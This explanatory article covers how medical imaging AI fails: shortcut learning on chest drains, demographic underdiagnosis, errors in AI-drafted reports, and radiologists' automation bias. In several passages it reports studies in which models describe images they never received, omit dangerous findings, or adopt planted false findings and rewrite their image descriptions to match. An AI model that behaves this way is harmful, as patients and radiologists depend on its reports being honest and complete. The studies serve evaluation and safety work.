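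In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the public release of the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one treated with a drain is usually harmless, so the network was worst at detecting pneumothorax in the patients who most needed it found.

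This is a subgroup failure, in which a model performs poorly on one kind of patient but its good average performance hides the problem. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain.

| | Patients | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Without a drain | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 933 | 67 | 93.3% |

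The model misses 40% of the patients who still need the diagnosis, despite its high overall sensitivity of 93.3%. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, its sensitivity would be 60%. The developer could raise the overall figure to 96% by detecting every patient with a drain, without improving detection in patients who don't have one.

An untreated pneumothorax may be harder to see, which could explain the gap in AUC even if the network did not rely on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence of such reliance. Across two datasets and both sexes, models gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax.

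A model can also fail in a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. It found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the cervical region, a less common location. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total, so missing more of them barely changed the overall sensitivity.

### Whether newer models still do this

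Foundation models learn from very large collections of images, often with the matching reports, and users can apply them to many tasks. They may still rely on shortcuts despite this broader training. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models, and five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than guessing in another of their tests.

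The most stable result comes from Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*. They trained a small classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of those six models. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable difference between men and women.

The small drain gap is less reassuring than it seems. The paper's patient counts suggest that it compared patients who had drains only with each other, in which case the presence of a drain could not help the model tell which of them had a pneumothorax. The drain labels are also doubtful. Software had labeled 46% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax as showing a drain, which seems high, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labeled as having none.

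*RoentMod* (2025) describes a different test, in which a generative model adds a single disease to a normal X-ray. In every diagnostic model tested, this changed the scores for all the other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the score for a hernia. Flaws in the synthetic images may explain some of these results, such as the two foundation models' tendency to detect fluid in the lungs whichever disease had been added. But models also differed a great deal on the same images, so flaws in the images cannot explain all of the results.

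Vision-language models, the type behind the newest draft reports, can fail on an entire diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five small open models yes-or-no questions about seven findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each. They then repeated the pneumothorax test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. One model answered "no" to almost everything. The results for the other four were:

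| Model | Accuracy across seven findings | Pneumothoraces found, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothoraces found, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 38% | 47% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67% | 86% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are striking, but a careful buyer would have rejected the bottom two models anyway, because a coin toss scores 50%. The top two rows are more worrying. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick MedGemma, which finds far fewer pneumothoraces than Lingshu. (Lingshu also raises more false alarms, in 25% of the negative SIIM-ACR images against 5%.)

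The two failing models described what a collapsed lung would look like and then stated, with no hint of doubt, that it was absent. Rewording the question and using full-resolution images did not help Qwen, and a version of Qwen ten times larger found only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14. Yet a simple classifier applied to the failing models' internal signals could partly distinguish images with a pneumothorax from those without one, so the models contained some information about the pneumothorax that their answers did not reflect.

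All of these tests used research or openly available models, not products cleared for clinical use. The results show that newer designs can still fail in these ways, but a hospital cannot use the results to estimate the errors of a product it has bought.

### Who gets missed more often

Patients also differ in ways that hospitals record, such as age and sex. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections, separately and combined, totaling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding".

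In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further, and Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The same groups generally had fewer false alarms, so the models were too inclined to label these patients healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind.

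Checking only the patients a model clears could fail to reveal that it misses illness more often in one group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 young patients are ill and the model misses 15 of them (30%). Among 1,000 older patients, 400 are ill and it misses 40 (10%). If it clears every healthy patient, 1.6% of the cleared young patients are ill, compared with 6.3% of the cleared older patients. The model looks safer for young patients, although it misses three times as large a share of those who are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal for both age and sex.

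Their results varied between collections. In the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though there were few images of patients over 80. Software extracted the labels from the original radiology reports, so any bias in the reports or the extraction would distort the measured gaps. The performance of the six foundation models that Sourget and colleagues tested varied more with age than with sex or race. The evidence is therefore more consistent for age gaps than for sex or race gaps.

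Radiologists can also miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others, so a model is most fairly judged against them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the foundation model CheXzero with three radiologists on the same 666 chest X-rays. For three findings, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. The size of these differences is uncertain because the 666 images include few patients with each disease in each group.

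One possible cause is that a model can infer a patient's race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious features that might explain this predicted race much less well, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and 0.61 for breast density combined with age. The networks could still predict race after filtering had removed all recognisable anatomy from the images. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible, and the three in the CheXzero study did barely better than chance.

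The ability to predict race may not extend to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not generalize well to another institution. The predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

### When a correction does not travel

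A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated this by training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient characteristic and the training method. In the combinations they highlight, models whose internal signals revealed more about a patient's age, sex or race also had larger gaps between patient groups in how often they missed disease. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the models used those characteristics as shortcuts.

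Some of the training methods aimed to correct the gaps, for example by giving more weight to the worst-served group or by removing information about the patient's group from the network's internal signals. These methods worked on new patients from Boston. In detecting an enlarged heart, standard models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the corrected models could nearly close it with little loss of overall accuracy.

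The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. This introduced distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was weak. Fairness carried over better in the other eight, almost perfectly in one case. A local correction is therefore sometimes useful, but it may not last.

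A model that is fair without any correction at one hospital can also become unfair at another. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford was almost equally likely to miss disease in men and women there. On the Boston images, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. On average, the models that retained the least information about patients' characteristics had smaller gaps between patient groups at new hospitals than the models that had looked fairest in Boston.

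### Why one case at a time is not enough

Routine clinical checks can correct individual errors of this kind, because a radiologist who sees the edge of a collapsed lung will report it even if the software misses it. But noticing that the model keeps failing in patients without drains requires comparing patients, and a radiologist reads one patient's scan at a time. A missed pneumothorax looks like an isolated mistake, while each correct flag on a patient with a drain gives the radiologist another reason to trust the tool. Heatmaps, which show the areas that influenced a score, do not compare patients either.

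The number of cases needed to detect a gap depends on its size. With the 97% and 60% in the pneumothorax example, about 20 patients with a drain and 20 without would probably be enough, provided that someone thought to compare the two groups. Smaller gaps require far more cases. If a model misses 20% of cases of a disease in men and 25% in women, a hospital would need about 1,100 confirmed cases in each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means scans of 22,000 men and 22,000 women, with a reliable diagnosis for each patient.

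Human judgment works much better once someone has collected the errors. The radiologist discovered the drain problem by reviewing the network's mistakes as a set. At Mount Sinai, the researchers noticed the differences between the two departments' scanners only when they reviewed the images after a network had already distinguished between the two.

Subgroup audits do this comparison systematically, but they can only group patients by recorded information. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such audits miss failures tied to image properties that never enter the clinical record. The original NIH release listed each patient's age and sex but not who had a chest drain, so an audit based on those records would not have found the pneumothorax failure.

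## Draft reports: missing findings, invented findings and errors passed between systems

A detection model scores each disease on its list. A model that drafts reports can make more kinds of error because it has to cover everything worth mentioning in the scan and put it into sentences.

### How a scan becomes sentences

A vision-language model has two main parts. The image encoder, a neural network, cuts the scan into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language model, the type of network behind chatbots, takes in these lists along with text such as the reason for the exam. It calculates a probability for every word that could begin the report, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word. The probability of a whole report is therefore a product:

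P(report) = P(word 1 | scan, context) × P(word 2 | scan, context, word 1) × P(word 3 | scan, context, words 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Developers train the model on old scans paired with radiologists' reports, adjusting its parameters to make the words of those reports more probable. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used 3.1 million exams from 806,000 patients to develop MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, described in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. Models of this kind can also take in the patient's earlier X-ray and report, so the draft can describe what has changed.

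The model predicts each word from the preceding words as well as the scan, and radiology reports are so repetitive that the preceding words are often enough. If 98 of every 100 training reports contain "no pneumothorax", a model that ignored the scan and always wrote that phrase would match 98 of them. Standard training also gives every word the same weight, so an error on "left" counts no more than an error on "the". A model can therefore learn to produce well-written reports while making little use of the scan.

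In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without attaching them. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions commonly used in AI testing raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

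The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, and did the same for brain MRI, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs. Overall, the model diagnosed disease much more often than it reported a normal result, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. In a hospital, a model that behaved this way could write a report for a scan that had failed to upload.

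Reading the text would not expose the problem, because descriptions of imaginary images looked just like descriptions of real ones. Good test scores may not rule it out either. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. This is a flaw in the benchmark, and it doesn't show how much a model relies on a scan when it receives one. The study did not test commercial drafting products.

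When a model is moved to a new hospital, its reports can match the images less closely. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* warns that differences in reporting style, disease prevalence and scanning can make reports generic, repetitive and only loosely tied to the patient, even when they read fluently.

### The errors a draft can contain

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares a draft with a reference report, finding by finding. It labels each finding correct, partly correct, incorrect, missing or spurious, and records disagreements over ten attributes, such as location and size. The table applies this scheme to six common errors, using invented examples.

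| Error | What the scan shows | What the draft contains | How RadMatch records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | A 9 mm lung nodule | No mention of a nodule | Missing |
| Fabricated finding | Normal lungs | "Small left pneumothorax" | Spurious |
| Wrong side | A mass in the right kidney | "Left renal mass" | Laterality error |
| Wrong severity | A large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | "Small pleural effusion" | Grade error |
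| False comparison | A nodule that has grown from 6 to 9 mm | "Unchanged nodule" | Comparison error |
| Misplaced certainty | An obvious fracture | "Possible fracture" | Certainty error |

One draft can contain several of these errors and still include a useful finding. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reproduces an example from *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025). The AI draft correctly reported a broken left collarbone, which the radiologist's report had missed. It also reported a left pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and referred to a CT scan that the model had never received. The model probably learned to do this from real reports, which often mention other exams.

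The seriousness of an error depends on the patient and on why the doctor ordered the scan. RadMatch grades each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine, and counts an error as significant unless the grade is routine. Corbière and colleagues give the example of a CT scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The reference report rules out a clot and describes moderate fluid in the lungs. The draft does not mention clots, reports no fluid and adds a pneumonia, which makes three significant errors. Omitting the clot result is significant even though the result was normal, because it answered the doctor's question. The draft also describes stable wear in the spine as worsening, but RadMatch treats this error as routine and does not count it.

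Radiologists rate fewer report errors as clinically significant than an outsider might expect. To check their software, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports in three versions each and plant up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists compared each version with the original. Across 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors, mostly invented findings and misplaced certainty, but rated only 29% of them significant. On average they logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the language model had planted, even with the original report in front of them. Some planted errors may have seemed too trivial to log, and the radiologists probably overlooked others. Raw error counts are therefore hard to compare across studies.

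RadMatch also treats any finding absent from the reference report as absent from the patient. If the reference in the collarbone case had been the radiologist's report, RadMatch would have counted the real fracture as an error by the AI. In the paper's tests, most of the 13 CT models made more significant errors than a fixed template that describes a normal scan without using the image, because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. Some of the "unsupported" findings may have been real disease that the original radiologist missed, so the models may be somewhat better than these results suggest. Several of the ten chest X-ray models did beat the template.

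### Why an omission is hardest to catch

An omitted finding is harder to catch than a false or inaccurate one. A radiologist who reads "small left pneumothorax" in a draft knows where to look, and a mistake about side, size or change over time also points to a place in the scan. To discover an omission, the radiologist has to search the whole scan as if the draft did not exist, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. A stock phrase such as "the lungs are otherwise clear" can make the omission even harder to catch by suggesting that the rest of the lungs have already been checked.

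Omissions are also hard to find in hospital data. Mosaic Clinical Technologies monitors how often radiologists keep or change the findings in its AI drafts. Deleting an invented fracture leaves a record, but if the radiologist misses a tumour that the draft also missed, there is no edit and the case looks like agreement.

A model may leave out a finding it can report because the user asked about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 short written radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When the prompt asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude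 Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

These scenarios were synthetic text that already described the danger, so poor image analysis cannot explain the omissions. When a stricter prompt asked for a report on only the nodule, no model mentioned the danger, but that was what the user had asked for. The request for a work-up is more worrying because a doctor might easily phrase it that way and still expect to hear about a collapsing lung.

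Shin found a similar effect with images. He pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images and asked the same models to count pairs of ribs. Neither GPT model mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. Counting ribs is an artificial task, and two of the 12 images were not X-rays, though excluding them did not change the direction of the results. Across all seven models in the study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model reliably reported the dangers anyway, so a hospital would have to test its own product.

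### How drafts compare with radiologists' reports

Radiologists make all of these errors too, so AI drafts are best judged against ordinary reports. Hong and colleagues trained their model on 8.8 million chest X-rays with reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists then each judged three reports on each of 2,145 other X-rays, one by the model, one by a radiologist and one by GPT-4Vision, an early general-purpose model. They would have signed 70.5% of the Hong model's reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's. When they ranked the three reports on each X-ray, they put the Hong model's first in 60% of cases.

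Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, give the error rates from that study in a summary table. Missed findings affected 18.5% of judgments on AI reports and 17.8% on radiologists' reports. False findings affected 11.3% and 9.7%. (The review's running text prints a wrong count, 1,527, beside the 11.3%. The table's count of 971 out of 8,580 matches the percentage.)

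For the AI reports, the two error rates add up to 29.8%, close to the 29.5% of reports that readers would not have signed. Readers seem to have rejected a report when they noticed a missed or false finding and usually accepted it otherwise, so an acceptance rate depends on what readers notice. When the researchers instead checked the AI reports against radiologists' annotations for 13 types of finding, the reports included 1,821 of 2,190 findings (83.2%) and left out 369, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

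Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X on 600 exams, half of them chosen because they showed many tubes and catheters. Three of nine radiologists reviewed each report without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. The rate of critical errors was about 50% higher in the AI's reports than in the human-written ones (4.6% against 3.0%). The difference was statistically significant, though Sharma and colleagues describe the rates as comparable. The gap was widest for omissions. Errors that a reader could fix by editing an existing sentence were almost equally common in both.

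The third comparison, the blinded internal study by Mosaic Clinical Technologies, favors the AI. It covered 50 conditions across 237,905 exams: 71,707 CT exams, 100,000 chest X-rays and 66,198 X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints.

| Study | Measure | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Acceptable without changes | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| | Missed finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
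| | False finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Acceptable without changes | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| | At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| | At least one error within a sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| | Critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Mosaic Clinical Technologies | Chest X-ray report free of errors | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| | Significant error, other X-rays | 3.7% | 6.5% |

The studies defined errors differently, so only the two columns within each row are comparable. Mosaic's better result may reflect a better model or a weaker set of original reports. Its figures come from a company press release, published while Mosaic was seeking FDA authorisation. In it, Mosaic described the rate of significant errors for CT as comparable to or lower than the radiologists' but gave no percentages.

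Mosaic's headline figure, a 40% average increase in detection, counts confirmed findings that the AI added, so it does not measure how many findings the drafts omitted. For pneumothorax on chest X-rays, the increase was 46.5%. If the original reports had contained 100 real pneumothoraces and the AI had found 46 others, the increase would be the same whether the drafts also contained all of the original 100 or only 60 of them. The release does not report how many of the radiologists' findings were missing from the drafts, which is the number a radiologist starting from a draft most needs to know. Still, if the extra findings are real, the original reports omitted a great deal of disease, and drafts could help with omissions, the errors that are hardest for a person to catch.

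The wider literature is weak. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Only 36 reported a clinically relevant result, such as errors, acceptability or reporting time. Many relied on scores for how closely the wording matches the original report, which barely change when "left" replaces "right". The reviewers also had high concern about how 66 of the 68 technical studies handled failed or unusable reports.

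### Confidence without accuracy

A radiologist can use a model's "possible" and "probable" to decide what to check first, provided that these words match how often the model is right. Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, now tests whether they do. For the first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues gave 50 cases to radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose models. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. About three months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported a score of 51% for Gemini 3 Pro.

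The 2026 version has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating with each diagnosis. A fully confident answer earns 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. If two models each get 120 cases right with full confidence, the one that gives confident wrong answers on the other 80 scores 400, while the one that answers "I don't know" on them scores 1,200.

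Human experts scored 988.7 on this scale and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts in plain accuracy, so the remaining gap has more to do with when models abstain than with how well they diagnose. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

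The test asks for one diagnosis per case, whereas a draft must cover the whole scan, and it provides little evidence about specialised drafting products. Harrison.ai, which develops one, reports in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that no general-purpose model passed a single paper in its mock version of the British radiologists' exam. The company stands to gain from that result, but the newer part of the exam requires written reports on abnormal scans, which is closer to the work of drafting.

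### When one system's error becomes another's input

Hospitals increasingly connect these tools. A detection model may pass its findings to a model that drafts the report, which passes the draft to software that writes the impression, which in turn feeds software that schedules follow-up. If the detection model misses a nodule, the later tools will omit it too unless one of them also examines the scan. If it reports a nodule that isn't there, the impression repeats the error and the patient gets a follow-up appointment. The nodule then appears in the draft report, the impression and the follow-up booking, which can look like confirmation even though all three depend on the same mistake.

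A later model that sees the scan could in principle correct the error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this with agents, which are language models that can call other software. Each agent looked at a medical image, answered a yes-or-no question, then received a false finding and answered again. The false finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to call or from a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only images on which the agent's first answer was right.

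| Agent | Switched to the wrong answer after the tool's false finding | Switched after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The newer models look much more resistant to a faulty tool, but part of this is an artefact. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, so it did not receive the false finding in the other seven. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it mostly disregarded the tool. An agent that does this avoids the tool's errors but also gains little when the tool is accurate.

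None of the models offered much protection against the sentence attributed to a radiologist. Roy and colleagues cannot tell whether the word "radiologist" was responsible, because the two versions also differed in format and in whether the agent had to ask for the finding. The percentages are rough because the pilot used only 20 images and one company's models, and covered far fewer than the 251 questions originally planned. But the direction of the difference was consistent, since no agent accepted the tool's finding on a case where it rejected the sentence.

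A language model that reviewed the agents' explanations found almost none that mentioned a conflict with the false claim. On one X-ray, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape. After the false claim, it described overexpanded lungs and a flattened diaphragm, and noted that this agreed with the radiologist. Anyone reading only the final answer would see what looked like a confident description of the image. Telling the agents to check automated findings against the image seemed to help (Haiku's errors after the tool's finding fell from 15 to nine), but the sample was too small to be sure.

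A signed AI draft can create the same situation in a hospital, because it enters the patient's record as a radiologist's report. Suppose a draft in January omits a 6 mm nodule and the radiologist signs it. In July the nodule measures 7 mm, and the drafting model receives the January report as context. The model may describe the nodule as new, which suggests a faster-growing disease than the patient has, or it may follow the earlier report and omit the nodule again. To see that the nodule was already there in January, the model or the radiologist would have to compare the July scan with the January images instead of relying on the report.

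## Why radiologists miss AI errors they are asked to check

Except in autonomous reporting, a radiologist is supposed to catch the AI's errors before they reach the patient. This requires judging the scan independently while the AI's answer is on the screen, which radiologists often can't do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and researchers first described it in aviation.

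A review can fail in several ways:

- The radiologist accepts a false alarm or a wrong rating that the image does not support.
- The AI marks nothing, and the radiologist stops searching too soon.
- The radiologist starts from a draft and changes too little of it.
- The AI is right so often that the radiologist is no longer looking for errors when one arrives.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

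| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists graded only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, while the most experienced got five or six right. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Grading a mammogram too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and grading it too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

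These results may not carry over to clinical practice, because the experiment used no real AI and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every case, so the experiment does not show how well they would have graded the 12 mammograms alone. Part of each gap in the table comes from the help that correct suggestions gave them.

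But the high error rate could bias the result in either direction. A reader who sees wrong suggestions in nearly a third of cases may notice that the system is unreliable, while a radiologist whose software errs once in 50 cases gets much less warning.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. They read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

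The three least experienced readers had spent a year or less in neuroradiology. They were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software. For the middle group, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance.

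The software also raised overall sensitivity from 88% to 97%, almost entirely because the least experienced group improved from 69% to 100%. Overall specificity stayed at 79%. But Kim and colleagues chose the scans for their true and false alarms, not for aneurysms that the software had missed, so the gain does not account for aneurysms that readers might miss because the software did not flag them.

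Radiologists may accept a false alarm for reasons other than poor judgment. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Doctors also over-trust human experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally with either label.

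### When the software marks nothing

Many of the readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the harm this kind of trust can do. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms again with Lunit's software.

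The set included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six.

On 14 other cases, the software had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer. The readers' specificity on these cases rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what one would expect from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The software displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, with the score beside the mark, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive unaided. Only two did so with the software, whose marks there scored 35 at most.

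The order of the rounds could also explain the main result, since every reader worked without AI first and with it second. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. The eye-tracking data offer only modest support for the explanation that readers searched less. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a drop of 6%, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

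Roy and colleagues cite an older experiment in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software caused readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. US practices widely adopted the software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), attributes this partly to how radiologists read alongside the software.

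The eye-tracking team wants manufacturers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. Dismissing them takes time, however. The median reading took 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

### Starting from a draft

Anchoring means holding on to the first information one receives despite later evidence against it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) also describes "satisfaction of report", in which a radiologist accepts an earlier report without reassessing the images. A draft encourages both because the radiologist receives a finished report before forming an opinion.

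Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested this directly on a small scale. They used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans and to plant one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three readers, two of them still in training, edited either a draft or a standard template into a final report. An experienced radiologist then found about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 final reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates. The drafts also cut median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds.

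This result is mildly reassuring, but a difference of three errors could easily be due to chance, and the design favoured the drafts. The template described a normal scan, so it omitted every abnormality. The screen also highlighted each abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which drew attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which sells drafting software.

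In a larger experiment, five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. Their sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*, so the weakest readers improved substantially. But the range of specificities also narrowed, from 84.9–93.4% to 85.2–87.3%, so the reader with the fewest false alarms now had more. This pattern is consistent with anchoring, in which readers move towards the draft whether or not it is better than their own reading.

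Radiologists may also check less as they get used to a tool. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* followed five radiologists through seven batches of chest X-rays, 756 in total. The time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of AI drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers interpret this as growing confidence, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. If the drafts were no better in the last batch than in the first, the radiologists were accepting some that they would have edited earlier. They may have become less particular about wording or less careful in checking.

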